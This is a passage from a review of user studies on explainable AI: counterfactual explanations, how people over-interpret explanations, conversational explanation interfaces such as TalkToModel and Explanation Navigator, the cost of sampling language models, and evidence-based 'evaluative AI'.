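In the third block, people with interval counterfactuals chose the model's estimate more often when they could see all ten features. The estimated effect, 3.99 in log-odds, multiplies a person's odds of choosing the model by about 54. Effects this large can arise when many participants make the same choice almost every time, so the figure is hard to interpret. The increase probably improved accuracy here, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. But the experiment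 never varied the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified, as Röber and colleagues acknowledge.

When three features were hidden, every group chose the model's estimate more than half the time, and explanations made no significant difference. A plausible reason is that people who lacked information saw little point in using their own estimates.

Earlier research on point counterfactuals is divided. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments by Warren, Byrne and Keane with more than 330 people in total. People who saw counterfactuals predicted a system's outputs better than people who saw causal explanations or no explanation. They also found changes between categories, such as from unemployed to employed, easier to understand than counterfactuals that mixed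 categories with numbers.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies with opposite results. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not reliably increase confidence or trust. A developer who chose between explanations by asking users which they preferred could therefore pick one they learn less from.

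### What people like in a counterfactual

Developers often score counterfactuals by formula instead of asking users, for example by the number of inputs that change or the distance from the original case. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether such scores match people's opinions. They generated counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. They then had 167 people rate 85 of the counterfactuals, with about 24 people rating each one. The ratings covered understandability, plausibility, detail, satisfaction and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate.

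Only one of the seven formulas correlated significantly with the average of these ratings. It measures how much closer the altered case is to real cases with the new label than to real cases with any other label. The correlation was 0.307, so the formula accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size.

Combining the formulas did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven formulas with five kinds of statistical model. On average, even the best kind of model predicted ratings less accurately than always guessing the average rating. When that model predicted satisfaction on the heart disease data, 95 of the 127 combinations beat that guess, but the average combination explained only about 7% of the variation and the best about a third. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the researchers could detect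 strong relationships but would probably have missed weaker ones.

The results also differed between datasets. One formula measures how unrelated the changed inputs are, and its correlation with overall ratings was negative for mushrooms and positive for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred simpler explanations for mushrooms and fuller ones for obesity. However, participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers don't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, people had the opposite preferences. Either way, a developer can't rely on one formula to choose good counterfactuals for every subject.

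Domnich and colleagues looked for qualities that predict satisfaction. In their study, 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals, and the analysis excluded 10 participants who failed quality checks. Besides overall satisfaction, participants rated seven qualities, including completeness, fairness and complexity. Feasibility (whether a person could make the suggested change) and trust (whether the change would bring about the desired result) best predicted satisfaction. The other five qualities together still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. Complexity was only weakly related to the other ratings, so more detailed explanations were not necessarily less satisfying.

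These predictions look much better than Liedeker's, but the comparison isn't fair. The same people rated satisfaction and the other qualities at the same time, so someone with a good general impression of a counterfactual may have given it high marks for everything. The formulas in Liedeker's study predicted opinions from the numbers alone.

Feasibility depends on the person, which may be one reason general formulas do badly. In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 people imagined being refused a loan and chose between two counterfactuals. They picked the one with the smaller standard distance about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had also made up weights for how hard each input is to change, but participants disagreed with the weights and with one another. One person would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than asked for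 a smaller loan.

The main study therefore gave each person their own weights. The weighted distance is

Σ w × |change in the input| / range of the input

where w is larger for inputs that the person finds harder to change. Suppose incomes in the lender's data have a range of 100 and debts a range of 50. For the refused applicant, an extra 10 of income and a reduction of 5 in debt are both a tenth of the range, so the standard distance treats them as equal. If the applicant finds income three times as hard to change, weights of 3 and 1 give distances of 0.3 and 0.1, and the search would recommend repaying debt.

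Forty-one people completed two interviews of about an hour each. On the first day, each chose between pairs of counterfactuals for 25 imagined refusals. The researchers used these choices to estimate a strength for each input, so that the difference between two strengths predicts how often the person would rather change one than the other. For example, if a person prefers changing debt to changing income three times out of four, the strength for debt is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. An input with a higher strength gets a lower weight, because the person is more willing to change it.

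On the second day, participants saw new pairs of counterfactuals, one nearer by the standard distance and the other nearer by their personal weights. They chose the one that matched their own weights 80.2% of the time. Only two of the 41 participants chose the standard version in most cases.

People also had limits on how much they would change. The interviewers raised the size of a change step by step until the participant refused it or switched to the other option. One participant refused any change that required a credit score above 780, which they thought would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out raising their income by more than 20% because that would mean finding a new job. Rounding the numbers made no difference, and people chose an income of $5,257.29 about as often as one of $5,500.

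Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a model that first removes any option beyond a person's limits, then picks the nearest remaining option, using that person's own weights to measure distance. It predicted the right choice in 27 of 32 cases, or 84%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 93%. The researchers acknowledge that the model may do worse with new people, because they built and tested it on the same interviews.

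The credit study is good evidence that people disagree about which changes are easy. It did not test whether participants understood the lender's model, and nobody had to earn more or repay anything. A person may prefer to increase their income when this only takes a click, but later find that repaying debt would have been easier.

The situation also affects which kind of explanation people want. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six puzzling events in a smart home or office, where devices follow automatic rules. For each event, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. For example, the causal explanation for a dim light was that only one person was in the room. The counterfactual was that the light would have been at full brightness if someone had connected a device to the projector.

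Neither type was the clear favourite, though most people wanted some explanation. Causal explanations did better when time was short, and counterfactuals when people wanted to change what had happened. In ratings afterwards, participants much preferred the wording of the causal explanations (4.24 compared with 2.94 on average). They rated the content of the counterfactuals only slightly higher (3.65 compared with 3.53), a difference that could easily be chance with 17 people. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, and six events are too few to separate the effect of time pressure from the other differences between them.

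One of Trapp's examples shows how a counterfactual can satisfy a formula and still disappoint. Alice walks into her living room and wants the lamp off. The system looks for conditions that would have kept it off, excluding those nobody can control, such as the weather and the time of day. Its answer is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This is true and requires only one change, but it doesn't help Alice, who wants to sit in the room in the dark.

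### Reading too much into an explanation

People who understand an explanation may still read more into it than it states. For example, if either an income of 50 or a debt of 15 would have been enough for approval, an applicant told only about the income might conclude that debt didn't matter. The counterfactual gives one change that would have worked but doesn't show how much each input counted.

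Xuan and colleagues measured this kind of mistake with 200 people in the UK. Participants read about a model that predicts whether someone is at high risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose level and body mass index. About half saw explanations of a decision tree, and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs as the lender's formula does. Both models are simple enough that the researchers could make sure every explanation was faithful, so any misunderstanding had to come from the reader or the presentation.

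Each person saw four types of explanation:

- a chart of how important each measurement was to the model
- a map of how the prediction for one person would change with two of the measurements
- a counterfactual, for example that the model would have predicted a low risk if the person's glucose level had been 150 and their body mass index 30
- the model itself, as a tree or a formula

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second. For example, the importance chart showed how much each measurement counted, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk, so the correct answer to a statement that higher insulin raises the predicted risk was "impossible to infer".

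People understood the importance chart and the map best, but they also read too much into them most often. They found the counterfactual and the full model harder to understand, and drew fewer unsupported conclusions from them. People who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognized that the explanation didn't settle the matter.

The study's design may exaggerate the apparent trade-off between clarity and over-interpretation. Someone who doesn't understand a formula will probably answer that they can't infer anything from it, which counts as the right response to the second statement. So an explanation could seem less misleading only because fewer people understood it. This would also help explain why people who gave the right response were less confident. Each type of explanation also needed its own statements, and some false conclusions are more tempting than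 others.

Other research has found the same mistake. Xuan and colleagues describe a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who saw explanations of single predictions drew conclusions about how the model worked in general. An applicant makes this mistake if they pass on their own income target to a friend with a larger debt.

Technical knowledge does not reliably protect people. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed people with and without a background in AI three robots that crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three took exactly the same steps. One gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language, another only described its actions, and the third displayed the numerical estimates of how good each action was that determined its choices.

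Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, and the people with an AI background were more likely to do so. Both groups also found uses for the explanations that the researchers had not intended. The study measured impressions, such as how intelligent each robot seemed, and did not test whether people could predict what the robots would do. But it suggests that developers who find an explanation convincing should not assume that it is clear to others, or even that they have understood it correctly themselves.

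Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding a second type of explanation to fill the gaps. A lender could add to its counterfactual that other changes might also lead to approval, and that the figure applies only to this applicant. That would correct the two mistakes above if applicants read it. A second explanation could also give people more to misinterpret, so a lender should test the combination first.

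### Paid participants and real applicants

Few developers of counterfactual methods have tested them on people. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues in which only 21% of studies included users, and 7% compared different methods with users. The experiments above are therefore an improvement. Those that randomly assign people to explanations can show whether an explanation causes better answers on a particular test, but it is harder to apply the results to a bank or a hospital.

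Most of the participants had no professional knowledge of the subject. Such people are suitable for studying loan applicants, though even the online participants were not typical of the public, since nearly all of Röber's had a university degree. They are less suitable for studying doctors, who have knowledge that a model lacks and can notice when a suggested change makes no medical sense. In Domnich's data, the ratings that people with medical training or machine learning experience gave counterfactuals showed noticeably different patterns from those of other participants.

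The tasks were also short. Röber's participants judged 70 houses in about 25 minutes for £1.50, plus a chance to win a £50 gift card. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that people in such a study may not be motivated to think hard. Someone selling their own house would probably study the explanation more closely. As with confidence scores, people might respond differently after months of daily use.

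The biggest gap is between choosing a counterfactual and acting on it. A refused applicant knows whether their employer is likely to give them a raise and whether their brother will want his loan repaid. A study participant who imagines being refused has to invent or ignore these details. Participants' ratings and choices can help a developer discard advice that nobody would follow, but they can't show that people would follow the rest.

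A lender could find out by giving every refused applicant the main reasons for the decision and giving a random half of them a counterfactual as well. A year later, it would compare how many in each group had reapplied and been approved, and later still, how many had repaid. If 20% of applicants would normally get a loan within the year and the counterfactual raised this to 25%, the trial would need about 1,100 people in each group, according to the sample size formula used earlier for edited letters. That is far more than any of these experiments recruited, but a large lender routinely refuses that many people.

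## Combining the questions in one interface

An applicant who is refused a loan and learns that an income of 50 would have been enough may next ask how sure the model was, or why a neighbour with the same income got a loan. These questions need different methods, and few applicants or loan officers know which one to use, but an interface can choose for them.

### From a question to a calculation

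Such an interface could handle a question in six steps:

1. Recognize the type of question. "My neighbour got a loan, so what's wrong with my application?" is a why-not question, although it contains neither word.
2. Ask for the foil if it is missing. An applicant who types only "Why?" could choose between the neighbour's approval and their own approval last year.
3. Choose a method that the available access permits. Without token probabilities, for example, a language model's confidence has to come from repeated answers or from its own statement.
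4. Run the method on the system.
5. Report the result with its own uncertainty, such as the margin of error on a difference between two approval rates.
6. Decline if no method can answer. The lender's formula can't show whether paying off a debt would make this applicant more likely to repay the loan.

If the applicant asks an ordinary chatbot whether an income of 50 would have changed the decision, it can write a plausible reply without running the lender's model. That reply has all the weaknesses of a self-explanation, and it lacks even the small amount of self-knowledge that models have, because the chatbot is describing a different system. In the six-step design, a language model may still interpret the question and word the result, but the result comes from the lender's model.

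Two systems from 2026 divide the work this way. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) presents a system for explaining automatic controllers, in which one language model agent works out what the user wants to know and selects the tools. An optional second agent checks that everything ran as expected. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents to answer questions about plans, and its design doesn't depend on any particular explanation method.

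### How TalkToModel translates a question

The best-documented system of this kind is TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) presented in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. It translates each question into a short program and runs the program on a prediction model. Suppose a doctor asks how a glucose level ten points lower would affect the predicted risk of diabetes for men over twenty. The program selects the men over twenty, subtracts ten from their glucose levels and computes the new probabilities. If the doctor then asks, "What if you raised it instead?", the program reuses the last group. Other operations search for counterfactuals, rank features or look for patterns in the model's errors. Together, all these operations cover 30 of the 31 questions that Slack and colleagues took from Liao's question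 bank.

TalkToModel writes its replies by filling in templates, so it can't invent a number. Translating the user's question into a program is less reliable. A small language model does this after training on 20,000 to 40,000 automatically generated pairs of questions and programs. The system restricts it to valid programs, but a valid program can still be the wrong one. The best version produced exactly the right program for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset. When a question needed a combination of operations that was not in the training data, the share fell to between 24% and 51%.

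If the interface mistranslates a question, the user gets a true answer to a different one. The replies restate which group and which change they apply to, so an attentive user can notice the mistake. Current language models would probably translate better, but restating the question would still be sensible.

TalkToModel also chooses between explanation methods. To rank features, it runs LIME with several settings and a version of SHAP. It then adds random noise to the features that each explanation ranks highest, and measures

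average of |f(x) − f(x + noise)|

where f is the model and x is the case. It keeps the explanation whose top features change the output most. This is a reasonable test of which inputs the output is sensitive to, but that can differ from how much each input contributed. For the refused applicant, income added 4 to the log-odds and debt subtracted 4, so they contributed equally. But the same amount of noise moves the log-odds twice as far when it is added to debt, so the test favours an explanation that ranks debt first.

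Slack and colleagues gave 45 healthcare workers and 13 people trained in machine learning ten questions about a diabetes model, five to answer with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard. The healthcare workers attempted 86% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 92% of those right. With the dashboard, they attempted 75% and got 66% of those right. Counting the questions they didn't attempt, they answered about 79% correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

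This is strong evidence that people find information faster by asking for it. One correct query could answer most of the questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required several steps through its menus. The study didn't test whether anyone could predict the model's output for a new patient, or tell when the model was wrong.

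### Better predictions and worse decisions

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested how well participants could predict the output of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One group chose questions about the model from a list and read the answers in a chat window, while the other read all the answers in a single report. Before and after this, both groups predicted the model's output for the same set of people without help.

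The chat group predicted the model better afterwards (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a random member of the chat group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time. But the chat group did not feel they understood the model better and were no more confident in their predictions.

The researchers recruited 200 people but analysed 107. They excluded, among others, anyone who justified a final prediction by citing an irrelevant attribute included as an attention check. People may have made this mistake because the explanations they were shown were confusing, so the exclusions could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

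Within the chat group, the people who improved most asked more questions. They typically asked which attributes mattered most and then what would happen if one of them changed. They used these what-if answers more than the people who improved least, yet both rated the answers the least useful. The comparison involved only 15 people of each kind, and those who improved most may have asked better questions because they were better learners.

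In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Four of the five groups could also get explanations from five standard methods, including SHAP, what-if queries and counterfactual search. The table shows what participants did when the advice contradicted their first answer, and the average time they spent on the whole study.

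| How people got explanations | Final accuracy | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chat with set questions | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Same chat, built around the person's own criteria | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Free chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

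Every way of giving explanations made people much more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. The effect was largest with GPT-4, and people using it kept only 11% of their right answers, significantly fewer than with the dashboard. The differences in final accuracy were not significant. According to the abstract, the chat gave people a better understanding of the system than the dashboard did, but the difference was not significant in the study's own tests.

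GPT-4 ran the same five explanation methods as the other interfaces, then described the results in its own words. Routing questions to real methods therefore doesn't prevent overreliance, and fluent wording may increase it. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan, and newer models might behave differently, so this result needs repeating.

Mindlin's finding and He's are compatible, since a person can predict a model's outputs without knowing which are mistakes.

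### Stating what an explanation can't show

Xuan's team found that people read too much into explanations, so they suggested stating the limits of each explanation and adding a second one to fill the gaps. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tests this combination.

The researchers first interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change with one input. All nine used the shape of the curves to judge which inputs had mattered most to the current score, but the curves don't show that. A dashboard with three kinds of explanation often failed to correct such mistakes, as did a chat that simply answered each question with the right kind. Some participants saw the new explanation as confirming what they already believed, and others ignored it.

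The Explanation Navigator therefore adds a check on whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. It has a written description of each type of explanation, covering its purpose, how it works and what can't be inferred from it. A language model compares the question with the relevant description. If the explanation can't answer the question, the system gives the reason, then runs a method that can.

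In an experiment with 316 people, two groups practised with a chat and a third saw only the explanation with a short note. Everyone then took a test without the chat, in which six of the ten questions had no answer in the explanation. This table gives the share of those six that people correctly marked "cannot tell":

| What people had during practice | Feature importance chart | What-if curves |
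|---|---|---|
| Explanation and a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that states limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chat that states limits and adds another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Someone who marked every question "cannot tell" would get full marks by this measure. But people who used the full chat also did about 13 percentage points better than the first group on the questions that had answers, so they hadn't just become more cautious. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study than that group, so some of the gain may come from extra practice. The experiment didn't test the chat that only routes questions, so the only evidence against that design comes from nine interviews.

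Telling users about a system's limits can make it seem worse to them. People who had the importance chart and a chat that gave only the system's limits rated the chart as less detailed than people who had no chat did. Adding a second explanation removed this difference.

### What a session costs

A session like this takes very little compute on an ordinary prediction model, and TalkToModel typically replies in under two seconds. Answering questions about a language model can require many more runs.

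Suppose the loan officer from the earlier example uses a language model that reads applicants' letters. The model refused the letter that mentions a divorce, and the officer asks how sure it was. The interface runs the letter ten times and gets seven refusals. The interface should report that the model would refuse this letter in roughly 40% to 89% of runs, and that this measures how stable the decision is, not whether it is right.

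The officer then asks whether the model would have approved the loan if the letter had not mentioned the divorce. The interface shows the officer the edited letter and runs each version 93 times, the number needed to detect a difference between approval rates of 30% and 50%. If the model approves 28 times with the divorce mentioned and 47 times without it, the interface can report that removing the mention raised the approval rate by about 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 34. If the officer asks whether this applicant would have repaid the loan, the interface should decline to answer, because running the model cannot determine that, however many times it is run.

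The session took 10 + 93 + 93 = 196 calls. At the Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, it costs about $11 if each call uses 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and about $89 if each call also uses 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. If each call takes 20 seconds, the session takes 65 minutes running one call at a time, or just over three minutes running 20 at a time.

The interface can save ten calls by counting the first ten runs towards the 93 runs of the original letter. It can also reuse those 93 runs for later questions, so each further edit takes 93 calls instead of 186. A control edit, such as a different street name, would bring the total to 279.

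The lender can do some of the work before anyone asks a question. A correction that turns raw confidence scores into realistic probabilities applies to every letter, so the lender should fit it in advance. Running every letter 93 times in advance is harder to justify. If officers question one letter in 50, the lender would make 4,650 calls for each letter that somebody asks about. The lender also can't precompute the results of edits that an officer thinks of during the session, or answers that depend on the officer's choice of foil. Whenever the model changes, the lender has to redo the advance work.

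Using fewer runs makes the test less sensitive. With ten runs of each version, the interface would detect the difference between 30% and 50% only about one time in seven. Ten runs are enough to detect a difference of about 60 points, so a quick test can find a very large effect but can't rule out a moderate one. Asking the model for its reasons takes a single call, but the answer only suggests what to test. An interface could show the quick test's result first if it describes a negative result as "no large effect found" rather than "the divorce didn't matter".

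Explanations also take up the user's time. In He's experiment, people with the GPT-4 chat took 40 minutes longer over ten applications than people without explanations, and their decisions were no more accurate.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

These interfaces all explain an answer that the system has already given. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this is the wrong starting point for many decisions. He imagines two advisers, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always states an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. When he described them during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

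Miller proposes building systems like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. He argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that even a contrastive explanation only defends that recommendation. An officer who asks "Why not approve?" learns what counts against approval, but not what counts in its favour. Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think.

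Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version in which people judged whether a house had a low, medium or high price. The system calculated how strongly each feature x supported each option h:

weight of evidence = ln [P(x | h) / P(x | any other option)]

A positive weight supports the option, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 40% of high-priced houses are new, compared with 10% of the others. Being new then has a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of a high price.

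One group saw the system's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices, also without the prediction. The third group made more accurate judgments than the other two. They relied less on wrong predictions than the first group, but were slightly more likely to go against right ones.

These results support Miller's proposal, but they don't show which part of it helped. No group saw a recommendation together with the evidence about all three prices, which might have worked just as well. Participants could also easily work out the recommendation, since the option with the most total evidence would usually be the system's prediction. They relied more on the evidence than on their own background knowledge, although one of Miller's aims is to make better use of human expertise. But they weren't experts,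 so they may have had little knowledge to add.

He and colleagues tried a related idea in the chat built around people's own criteria, which guided participants to explore the features they had relied on in their first decision. This chat made no significant difference to trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary one. But participants still saw the system's recommendation, so the comparison tests only part of Miller's proposal.

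Withholding the recommendation, like a warning, can make people less accurate if the system is usually right. Weighing evidence also takes more effort than accepting a recommendation, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer the easier option. A loan officer with a few difficult applications a week might well benefit from seeing the case for and against each decision. The applicant would still need the other kinds of answer, because the lender has already decided by the time they ask.
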